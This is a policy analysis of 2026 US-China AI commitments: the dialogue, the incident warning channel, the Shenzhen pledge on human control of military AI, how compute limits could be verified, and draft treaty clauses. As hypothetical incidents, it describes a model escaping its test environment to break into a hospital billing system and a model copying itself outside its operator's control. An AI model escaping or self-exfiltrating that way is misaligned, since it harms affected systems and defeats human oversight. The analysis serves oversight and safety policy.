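The Chinese government's text does not use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, although Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use it. The two governments' texts are otherwise almost identical, so officials had evidently agreed on the wording and then differed over the name.

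The difference matters if "SI" is more than a new name for AI. Most people who work on the technology use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid giving a warning could say that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". The Chinese term, "AI incident", is so broad that it could include a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian. Neither text has a clause establishing which version prevails, so in a dispute each government would quote its own.

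The dates differ too. A session on 20 October would have satisfied the American text and broken the Chinese one.

Holding a meeting by a set date was the easiest of the September promises to check, but the public still can't tell whether a session took place in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's comments afterwards mention a session, and by early December neither government seems to have announced one. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the November round.

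### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent had focused on the channel in the talks before the summit. Berkowitz points out that the announcement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, and what each side would tell the other.

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a model, and the model escapes its test environment and breaks into the billing system of an American hospital chain. The company notices and tells a ministry in Beijing. The ministry has to decide whether the incident is serious enough for a warning, and whether to call at once or wait until the company knows what happened. If it calls, the Americans may treat the warning as an admission of responsibility, ask for the model's records, or ask China to shut the model down. The published texts contain no rules for any of this. They don't even oblige China to call, because the governments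 promised to set up the channel but did not publicly promise to use it.

Governments also have an incentive to stay silent. A government that warns early exposes its own company to blame and perhaps to sanctions. If it says nothing, the victim may never find out whose model was responsible.

Neither government has said who will respond if the other raises an AI risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on their release, or negotiating with China about their risks. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies want to lead it. In China, the internet regulator, the police, the army, the Ministry of State Security and at least four other ministries and agencies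 have a stake, but none has clear authority to judge the dangers of the most advanced models. An American expert with an urgent warning might therefore reach a diplomat who first has to find out what it means.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing lines, including the Defense Telephone Link and the line between the two capitals, are too weak in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. China declined a call on the Defense Telephone Link after the 2023 balloon incident. The paper also gives examples of incidents that might prompt a warning: an autonomous system malfunctions, a non-state group steals a model and spreads it, or a hijacked AI system attacks infrastructure in several countries. A list like this would be a workable threshold for when to send a warning. The two governments may have agreed on a threshold in private, but they have not published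 one.

Even the 2015 pledge came with arrangements for carrying it out, including a ministers' dialogue with a schedule and a list of participating agencies. Neither government has described anything similar for the AI channel. The two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details".

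### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and in a single interview he described the agreement in three ways:

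- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions promise different things. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react. If the software that aims such a gun counts as SI, the first version forbids the gun from firing without a human. The second probably allows it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so machines could choose their own targets once a general had ordered an attack. All three require human involvement but don't define it, so someone who switches a system on in the morning could arguably count as involved in everything it does that day.

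China's public account does not confirm any of them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. It presents the AI statement as Xi's view of what the countries should do, whereas a few paragraphs earlier it says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The phrase about human control was not new, since Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported it from the September summit.

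The leaders may well have had the conversation that Bessent describes. Governments often leave things out of their official accounts, and Xi's general phrase is compatible with all three versions. But the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue in May within days of the summit, and it does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account this time. Until it does, American officials who want to hold China to the understanding have no Chinese statement to quote. In 2015 they had two, one in the published text and a broader one from Xi's press conference.

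Trump described the result more loosely, telling NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his approach with Xi's. Trump's remarks leave it unclear what he thinks he agreed to.

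### Chip restrictions, and the next meeting

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not buy. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips among the disputes the summit left open.

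The restrictions broke none of the AI commitments, since none of them mentions chips. Bessent insisted that competition over the technology would not affect the understanding on military use. He could be right, because a government that fears an accidental war has reason to keep humans in charge regardless of which chips it can buy.

But the chip restrictions put a different kind of pressure on China from the sanctions Obama threatened in 2015, which it could hope to avoid by hacking less. No public evidence suggests that China could get the restrictions lifted by responding promptly on the incident channel, or that Washington would tighten them if it didn't. The restrictions also strengthen a suspicion already common in Beijing. Kimmel reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

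Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. The published plans concern trade. The leaders have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports on each side and decide the future of their tariff truce. Neither government has announced that AI is on the agenda, but the meeting would be an obvious occasion for China to confirm the Shenzhen understanding, or for both governments to name the people who will run the channel.

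### How the commitments compare

The Geneva talks produced no promise, so the table leaves them out. It rates each promise on the six design features, using only what the governments have made public.

| Commitment | Specificity | Monitoring | Reciprocity | Response to breach | Updating | Domestic implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Medium | Weak | On paper only | None | No rule | Existing policy in the US, less clear in China |
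| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | Medium on dates, low on content | Strong | Moderate | None | No rule, but an open agenda | No clear lead agency |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Low | Weak | Strong, if both use it | None | No rule | No named staff |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Low | Weak | On paper only | None | No rule | Unclear |

The dialogue is rated "strong" for monitoring because each government knows whether the other attended, even if the public does not. The armed forces' use of AI is far harder to observe from outside. The two promises about human control are reciprocal only in wording, because neither side gives up anything in return for the other's promise. If China automated its nuclear forces, the United States would be very unlikely to retaliate by automating its own.

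The incident channel is in theory the most promising of the four, although its text is among the vaguest. Each side would get warnings that it could not easily get elsewhere, and could stop sending its own if the other kept silent. The 1972 naval agreement worked in a similar way, and was motivated mainly by a fear that both navies shared. Bessent's worry about criminals and terrorists with powerful models could motivate both governments too, since criminals could use a stolen Chinese model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. But the navies could see most violations for themselves, while a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether there was anything to report.

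None of the four promises includes a consequence for breaking it. This matters little for the nuclear statement as long as both governments want to keep it, but it could matter a great deal for the channel, because a government has the most to hide when it needs to warn the other side.

### Whether to sign anything

Some American analysts think the vagueness is an advantage. Just before the May summit, R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advised Washington to talk but sign nothing. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that a country could leave an agreement openly, as Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty in the 1930s after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. It also worries that a country could stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street considers AI especially open to both because outsiders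 cannot tell whether a research programme obeys a limit, and AI has no measurable equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

The argument about measurement is strong, but the two historical examples are weaker than they look. Until 1934 Congress had not authorized all the warships that the naval treaties allowed, so budgets also limited the American fleet. The biological weapons treaty required almost no sacrifice from the United States, since Nixon had already given up the weapons. R Street also writes that the honest parties never saw the Soviet violation coming, but in the 1980s Washington publicly accused Moscow of it.

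R Street objects to limits on what American companies may build, but the two governments have not agreed on any. R Street would welcome crisis channels, and even a consensus about AI in military systems. Its complaint about the American delegation applies more directly to what happened in September. It argues that Bessent's Treasury knows about tariffs and currencies and should not set technical standards for AI.

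MacCarthy and Schonander, who wrote for the Brookings Institution in July, want more contact than R Street does but hardly more commitment. They propose regular meetings of technical experts on three dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models and reduce the risks they find. They would not discuss export controls or China's access to American models. Washington would not press China to stop publishing its models for anyone to download, because China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

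*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an approach it calls "AI safety in parallel". Under this approach, each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and tells the other how, without making its efforts depend on what the other does.

Parallel action avoids the risk that worries R Street, because a country that gave nothing up cannot lose if the other cheats. But it also lacks reciprocity, the feature that best matched the outcomes of the older agreements. It should work for measures that each government wants anyway, such as testing a model for its ability to design a pathogen. It does not help with restraint that would hurt either side if it acted alone, such as slowing the development of the most advanced models. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September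 talks explore such a slowdown. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has also argued for agreements that would constrain China's AI and, modestly, America's.

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected the new talks to go better than those in Geneva because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. He mentions Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer would start with testing methods but withhold some details, such as the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data. He rejects any "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese promises. His evidence shows that some Chinese scientists share the American concern, but it is weaker evidence of the views of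 the officials who will take part in the talks, and officials were the source of the difficulty in 2024.

Chinese experts have mostly called for more talks and rarely for particular terms. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. In February, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relations. China's government also praised the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), but none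 of these statements specifies what China would give up in negotiations with the United States.

Warm statements don't guarantee useful talks either. According to Kimmel, some earlier efforts turned into an exchange of grievances, and unrelated issues derailed others.

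## What outsiders could check about an AI commitment

R Street's advice to sign nothing with China depends heavily on its claim that a research programme which obeyed an AI treaty would be "indistinguishable from one that violates the terms". Of its two historical examples, the Biological Weapons Convention supports this claim better than the Washington Naval Treaty. R Street cites the naval treaty because Japan withdrew, but Japan announced its withdrawal, so nobody had to detect it. The Soviet Union hid its breach of the weapons convention. AI chips have the same kind of dual use that helped it do so, since chips used to answer customers' questions today can be used to train a more dangerous model next month.

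Governments can check some AI promises directly. Each knows whether the other's delegation came to the AI dialogue. Once the incident channel is running, either side can test it by calling at three in the morning and timing how long a competent person takes to answer. A test call can't show whether the other side kept quiet about an accident it should have warned about. A government would need its own evidence of the accident and would have to trace it to a foreign model, much as it now traces cyberattacks to foreign hackers.

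R Street's conclusion does hold for the promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions, though for a different reason. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. An explanation would help only a little. Suppose an army handed over the complete log of a command centre, which no army would do, and it showed that an officer had approved a target four seconds after the software proposed it. The log would show that a human took part, but not whether the officer weighed the decision or approved it out of habit.

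R Street was mostly worried about a limit on how companies develop AI, which the two governments have not promised. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want such a limit, and propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in restricting how much computing developers use to train AI. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Fortune (2026), staff of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

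### A substitute for tonnage

R Street argues that AI has nothing like tonnage to measure, because a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what it can do. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. They argue that no such measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm, and that research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts in general would accept.

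This is a good argument against a treaty in which governments promise that their models will be harmless, but a much weaker one against a limit on the resources used to build a model, because those are physical. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips for months, and few companies can make those chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

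The closest equivalent to a tonnage limit would be a limit on the number of operations in a training run. The number of operations is a crude measure of danger, just as tonnage was a crude measure of fighting power. The limit would go out of date faster than a tonnage limit, since better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They would use verification to track the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defences before similar abilities spread.

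Checking can be divided into four questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared data centres also do something undeclared? Are there data centres that nobody declared? A government that wanted to cheat would do so in whichever way inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a violation 90 percent of the time on three of the questions and 20 percent on the fourth, that government would face only about a 20 percent chance of detection.

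Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence that could answer these questions: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so using several together would be more reliable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long many such methods would take to prepare, assuming strong political support and an adversary willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

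| Evidence | What it would show | What it would expose | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and new construction | Very little | Under a year |
| Register of chips | Who owns how many chips, and where | Size and location of data centres | Under a year |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout and equipment | Under a year |
| Signals that locate chips | Roughly where each chip is | Approximate location | 2–4 years |
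| Records of computing work, partly re-run | Whether the declared work took place | Code, data and models, unless well protected | Years of development |
| Power sensors and network recorders | Whether chips did undeclared work | How the chips are used, possibly more | Years of development; pilots in 2026 |
| Staff interviews and protected reporting | Almost any large violation | Whatever the staff know | Little preparation |

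### Finding the chips

Outsiders can already learn a good deal from public sources about where AI chips are and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, so an intelligence agency should be able to find more.

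Analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. They can do this reliably for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also can't easily tell whether the computers inside use AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track the chips than search for secret data centres. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Millions of older chips were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations.

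A register of chips would reveal less than one might expect. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspections are riskier for the data centre's owner, because inspectors would go inside to compare a random sample of chips with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but says they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Cameras and jointly guarded gates, like those outside missile factories under the 1987 treaty, could monitor the site between visits. Inspections threaten security less at a commercial data centre than at a military base, as long as the army doesn't run its own models in the same building.

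Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and using several servers narrows the area. This works only if the secret key that identifies the chip stays inside it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as accurate and unintrusive but still "novel", almost two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years.

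### Finding out what the chips did

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data hall still doesn't know what the chips are computing. The racks look the same whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model, so R Street's objection is strongest here.

The most direct check would require the operator to keep records of each computing job, including the code, the data and the model it produced. Inspectors would re-run random parts of the job on separate computers to see whether the results roughly matched. But Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may one day guard this information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest a computing room that both sides control. The inspecting government would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected government would control everything that left the room, so that little more than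 "pass" or "fail" got out. Rivals would find it hard to agree on such a room, and it has yet to be built.

Engineers are also working on devices that monitor the chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's machines and the outside world, to compare with the operator's declarations. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network recorders with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo adds that the startup Lucid Computing is testing methods on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, and Amodo's single rack is far smaller than a data centre with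 100,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea is for an operator to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would only have to check the networking equipment, not the code. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology, though it would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video.

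Outsiders could learn the most from security features inside the chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current features would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If existing chips proved too weak, replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart think adding a separate secure processor beside each chip would be quicker, with one or two years needed to develop the processors and about another year to produce and fit them.

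Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a simpler kind of record for AI companies that agree to slow down. A company would log every hour of chip use by purpose and publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share of computing used to make models more capable falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. They consider the basic version too easy to game, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. They also admit that research that makes models more capable is hard to define, so two honest auditors might disagree about the same project.

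### People who know

A large training project employs many people, and any of them might report a violation. Under a protected reporting scheme, an engineer could privately report any breach on a narrow list to a designated body without punishment. Baker and colleagues consider this one of the methods closest to being ready. They are less sure how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews have a similar weakness because they depend on how well people lie.

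Scher and Thiergart are more confident that both would work. The history of biological weapons gives them some support, because the West learned far more from one Soviet defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, than from the Soviet declarations. But Pasechnik talked after he had reached Britain. An engineer who stays in her own country has to rely on the government she is accusing to protect her, and that government may call her a spy.

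Outsiders can also work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in September that the company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and calls this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. It is a voluntary commitment by one American company, which could withdraw it. Amodei treats agreements with authoritarian governments as a separate step, and says such agreements would have to take the difficulty of verification seriously.

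### A declared training run

Suppose the two governments agree that any model trained with more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations must pass outside tests before its release. A company declares a smaller run, which will use 100,000 chips at one site for 100 days. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the run needs

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations,

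which is just under the limit. The company would exceed it with 16 percent more chips, or by running for 116 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s equals one kilowatt per chip, so the site should draw about 100 megawatts and use 240 gigawatt-hours of electricity over the 100 days.

| Sign | What the declaration implies | What would raise a question |
|---|---|---|
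| Cooling equipment in satellite images | A site of about 100 megawatts | Enough equipment for 200 megawatts |
| Electricity used | About 240 gigawatt-hours | 300 gigawatt-hours |
| Random sample of chips | Every chip in the sample is present | Missing chips |
| Records of computing work | 240 million chip-hours, all explained | Work that inspectors can't reproduce |
| Interviews with staff | A run of 100 days | Engineers who remember a longer one |

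The extra cooling would be weak evidence, because the company may be planning to expand. The extra electricity would be more serious, since 60 gigawatt-hours could power another 25,000 chips for the whole period and take the run over the limit. The electricity use could still have an innocent explanation, such as hot weather or other work at the same site, so the inspectors would have to ask the company about it.

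Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips had gone elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 60 chips chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They would not find chips that the company had never registered this way, so they also need the electricity figures.

If auditors could check the records with Dean and Larsen's error of 6 percent, 14.4 million chip-hours would remain in doubt, the equivalent of 6,000 chips running for 100 days. Those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of the limit, so the records would be good enough for this agreement. They would not be good enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁵, because the chip-hours in doubt would allow about twice that many operations.

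Even a perfect inspection would cover only this site, which has about half a percent of the world's advanced chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million chips to China, enough for 11 such runs at once if they are about as powerful as the ones in the example. American inspectors would have to account for most of those chips before they could learn much from the declaration about China as a whole. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem in the United States, with more chips to account for.

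### Sorting the promises

R Street's claim is therefore too broad. Outsiders could tell whether a programme complied with a rule on very large training runs if both governments had prepared for inspections, but they could not do so for a rule on small experiments.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| To hold a dialogue by a set date | Now | Each delegation sees who comes |
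| To keep an incident channel staffed | Now, once it exists | Either side can make a test call |
| To declare the chips at a large data centre | Now, if inspectors may enter | They can compare a sample with the register |
| To keep training runs below a limit | With preparation | They need trustworthy records and most chips accounted for |
| To release only models that have passed certain tests | With preparation | They must confirm that the released model is the one tested |
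| To use certain chips only for serving customers | With preparation | They need limited connections or reliable sensors |
| To avoid a line of research altogether | No | Small projects leave few signs |
| To keep human judgement in military decisions | No | A record of approval doesn't show judgement |
| To develop AI only for peaceful purposes | No | The same model can serve several purposes |

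"Now" refers only to the methods, because neither government has let the other's inspectors into its data centres. The public can check even less, as the uncertainty over the dialogue's November session shows.

Some promises can be checked only after preparation, and researchers have begun that work. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot of confidential safety tests, in which hardware is meant to keep each party's information secret from the other. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could still break the current hardware. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers discussed how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors could check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They don't speak for the US or Chinese government, and they say finding methods both countries would accept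 will take more research and testing.

Better technology would help less with the promises outsiders can't check, such as a ban on a line of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that inspectors would very likely know about the large data centres but might miss small secret ones, where forbidden research could continue. They could still check whether anyone used the results on the chips they monitor. Inspectors might therefore keep a forbidden algorithm off the largest machines without learning whether somebody had invented it.

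## How to word an AI safety clause in the light of the record

Until the two governments agree on which incidents should trigger a warning, neither can accuse the other of failing to send one, though either can test the incident channel by calling it. Without shared criteria, one side could also mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Better wording won't stop a government from being dishonest, but it can supply these criteria, and the older agreements suggest how.

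### Eight drafting choices

| Choice | Main case behind it | How well the case supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Name acts instead of intentions | The 1972 naval rules and the 2015 pledge | Well. A captain could see a breach, but an investigator couldn't see who stolen files were for |
| Define technical terms and exempt safety research | Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software | Well, though it is a single case |
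| Fix a trigger and a deadline | The eight-year American delay over that entry | Partly. A deadline exposes lateness but can't make a report true |
| Require a reply | The balloon call of 2023 | Partly. China might have refused anyway, but it would have broken a promise by doing so |
| Name the evidence that counts | The 2015 pledge and the missile treaty | Partly. Russia might have kept its missile even after agreed proof |
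| Set a review date | The Montreal Protocol | Weakly. Its members already agreed on the aim |
| Let willing parties update the text | Wassenaar since 2022 | Well for large groups, less so for two countries |
| State a graded response to breach | The tanker rules | Partly. A port can detain a ship but not a government |

Two countries can't outvote each other, so they need another way to update a technical list without unanimity. They can agree that a change takes effect unless one of them objects within a set time, much as changes to the EU's export list do. Each can also apply a stricter list to itself, as willing members of Wassenaar did. If other countries join later, those that accept a new entry can start using it among themselves.

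The response to a breach should hurt the offender more than the victim. If China failed to give a warning and Washington punished it by closing the incident channel, Washington would lose the next warning too. It would do better to ask about the failure privately, then hold a technical meeting, and suspend some other benefit that China values only if both steps fail. Most complaints between the American and Soviet navies did not need to go further than a meeting.

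Mussington wanted the 2015 pledge to come with agreed facts, agreed definitions and a procedure for discussing disputes. He also foresaw trouble from operations that began before the pledge and that a government had not yet reined in. Victims of hacking often take months to notice it, so the same problem would arise with AI incidents. A clause therefore needs a start date, and perhaps a few months in which either side can report older incidents without penalty.

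In the three drafts that follow, every number is illustrative. The right figures would depend on what each government's officials and companies could manage.

### Warning of serious AI incidents

The White House text of September only sets up a channel. Bessent described its purpose more fully on 10 November, and The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) reports his account. As a clause, it would read:

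> Either government can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its AI models.

The word "can" creates no duty, so a government that never called would still comply with the clause. "Will" is firmer and still suits a political commitment, whereas "shall" would suggest a treaty.

The phrase "its AI models" is ambiguous. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model for anyone to download, and a gang in Brazil uses it to rob an American bank, China may know nothing about the robbery. The duty should cover any model that an organisation in a country's territory trains, tests or operates, wherever the model came from.

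The worst word to use in an AI safety clause is "serious", because it lets the government with the most reason to keep quiet decide which incidents count. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal to cover incidents that threaten national security, which would have the same problem. Dropping the threshold would be no better, because there would be too many incidents to report. Lawfare points out that the public AI Incident Database already has thousands of entries. The US and China would do better to list a few kinds of event that require an alert.

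The list has to leave out espionage, because both countries' intelligence services presumably use AI to break into computers and neither country will agree to report that. So the draft covers only intrusions that the operator did not intend. This makes the wording depend on intent again, but that is less of a problem than it was in 2015, because the operator reporting an accident knows what it told its own model to do.

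> 1. Each government will warn the other when an AI model that an organisation in its territory trains, tests or operates does any of the following without its operator intending it: (a) enters a computer system in the other country, or one that the public in both countries uses; (b) disrupts power, water, hospitals, telephones or payments in the other country for more than one hour; or (c) copies itself outside its operator's control. It will also warn the other when someone steals an unpublished model.
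> 2. Organisations will report such events to their own government within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that they happened. That government will warn the other within a further 24 hours, even if it does not yet know the cause.
> 3. The warning will give the time, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped, and signs that can help the owner recognise it. It need not include the model, its code or the method of entry.
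> 4. The other government will acknowledge the warning within two hours and reply in substance within three days.
> 5. Neither government will treat a warning as an admission of fault, or publish it without the other's consent.
> 6. No warning is due if the owner of the affected system had agreed to let the model test it.
> 7. Technical staff will review the list in paragraph 1 every six months. Their proposed changes will take effect after 60 days unless either government objects. Either may apply a stricter list to itself.
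> 8. A government that suspects that the other failed to give a warning will present its evidence, such as network records or the model's own logs, at a private meeting within seven days. If it has no satisfactory answer after 30 days, it may suspend the exchange of testing practice. Both governments will keep the channel open.

Mussington saw value in direct contact between the two countries' computer emergency teams, the specialists who handle cyberattacks. These teams would be a sensible choice to take calls between the two countries.

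The promise not to publish or assign blame may matter more than the deadline. Suppose a warning costs a government 10 units of embarrassment, and getting caught hiding an incident costs it 25 in total. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the government does better to warn only if

25*p* ≥ 10,

so *p* has to be at least 40 percent. If confidentiality halves the embarrassment, 20 percent is enough. If the suspension in paragraph 8 then raises the cost of hiding to 50, the figure falls to 10 percent. These numbers are invented too, but a government that can't often detect concealment should try to make honesty cheaper as well as making silence more expensive.

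The exception for espionage is the draft's biggest weakness. A ministry could avoid reporting an accident by secretly reclassifying it as an intelligence operation. Russia used a similar exception to hide a missile programme. But if the government later had to explain the intrusion, it would have to admit either that its warning was late or that it had attacked a hospital on purpose.

### Human involvement in major military decisions

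No joint text exists for the Shenzhen understanding, so the nearest thing to a clause is one of the three descriptions Bessent gave CNBC, which a Reuters report quotes:

> No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

The governments could try to define "major" by ranking military dangers. A Brookings analysis argues that states need an agreed ranking method before they can decide which dangers to govern, and mentions risk as a common one. But risk depends on how likely an event is, and nobody has good figures for how often an AI system will misread a radar. Rival armies could argue about the probabilities for years, and would find it easier to agree on a list of acts.

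The nuclear statement of 2024 already names one, the decision to use nuclear weapons. It took a while to get even that far. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. A wider list would be harder to negotiate, so it should be short:

> 1. Each country's forces will fire on the other's territory, ships, aircraft or satellites only after an officer with authority to refuse has approved the attack.
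> 2. Before approving, the officer will see the target, the expected damage and the grounds for any selection made by software. Each approval will cover only the targets it lists and last no more than six hours.
> 3. Weapons may fire without approval at missiles, shells or drones already flying towards the people or ships those weapons protect.
> 4. An uncrewed ship will stay at least 500 metres from the other country's crewed ships, and an uncrewed aircraft at least 1,000 metres from its crewed aircraft, except to avoid a collision or rescue people.
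> 5. Photographs, video and radar tracks will count as evidence of a breach of paragraph 4. Each navy will answer the other's complaints within 14 days, and the two will meet every year to review complaints. After a third unanswered complaint in a year, either navy may publish its evidence.

The third paragraph exempts defensive guns based on what they shoot at. If it exempted "defensive systems" instead, an army could apply that label to almost anything.

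Outsiders can check compliance with the distance rule, unlike the first two paragraphs, because a crew can see a drone coming and measure how close it gets. The rule doesn't cover human judgement, but it would reduce the occasions when a machine's mistake could start a fight.

Reciprocity is again the difficulty, as it was with the Chinese copy of the 1972 rules. Uncrewed craft could make the two sides' interests somewhat more equal, since both navies are building them and neither wants to lose one to a collision. Beijing might still demand a far greater distance near its coast, to push American surveillance away. If so, negotiators should limit the rule to the distance between vessels, with no special terms for the coast.

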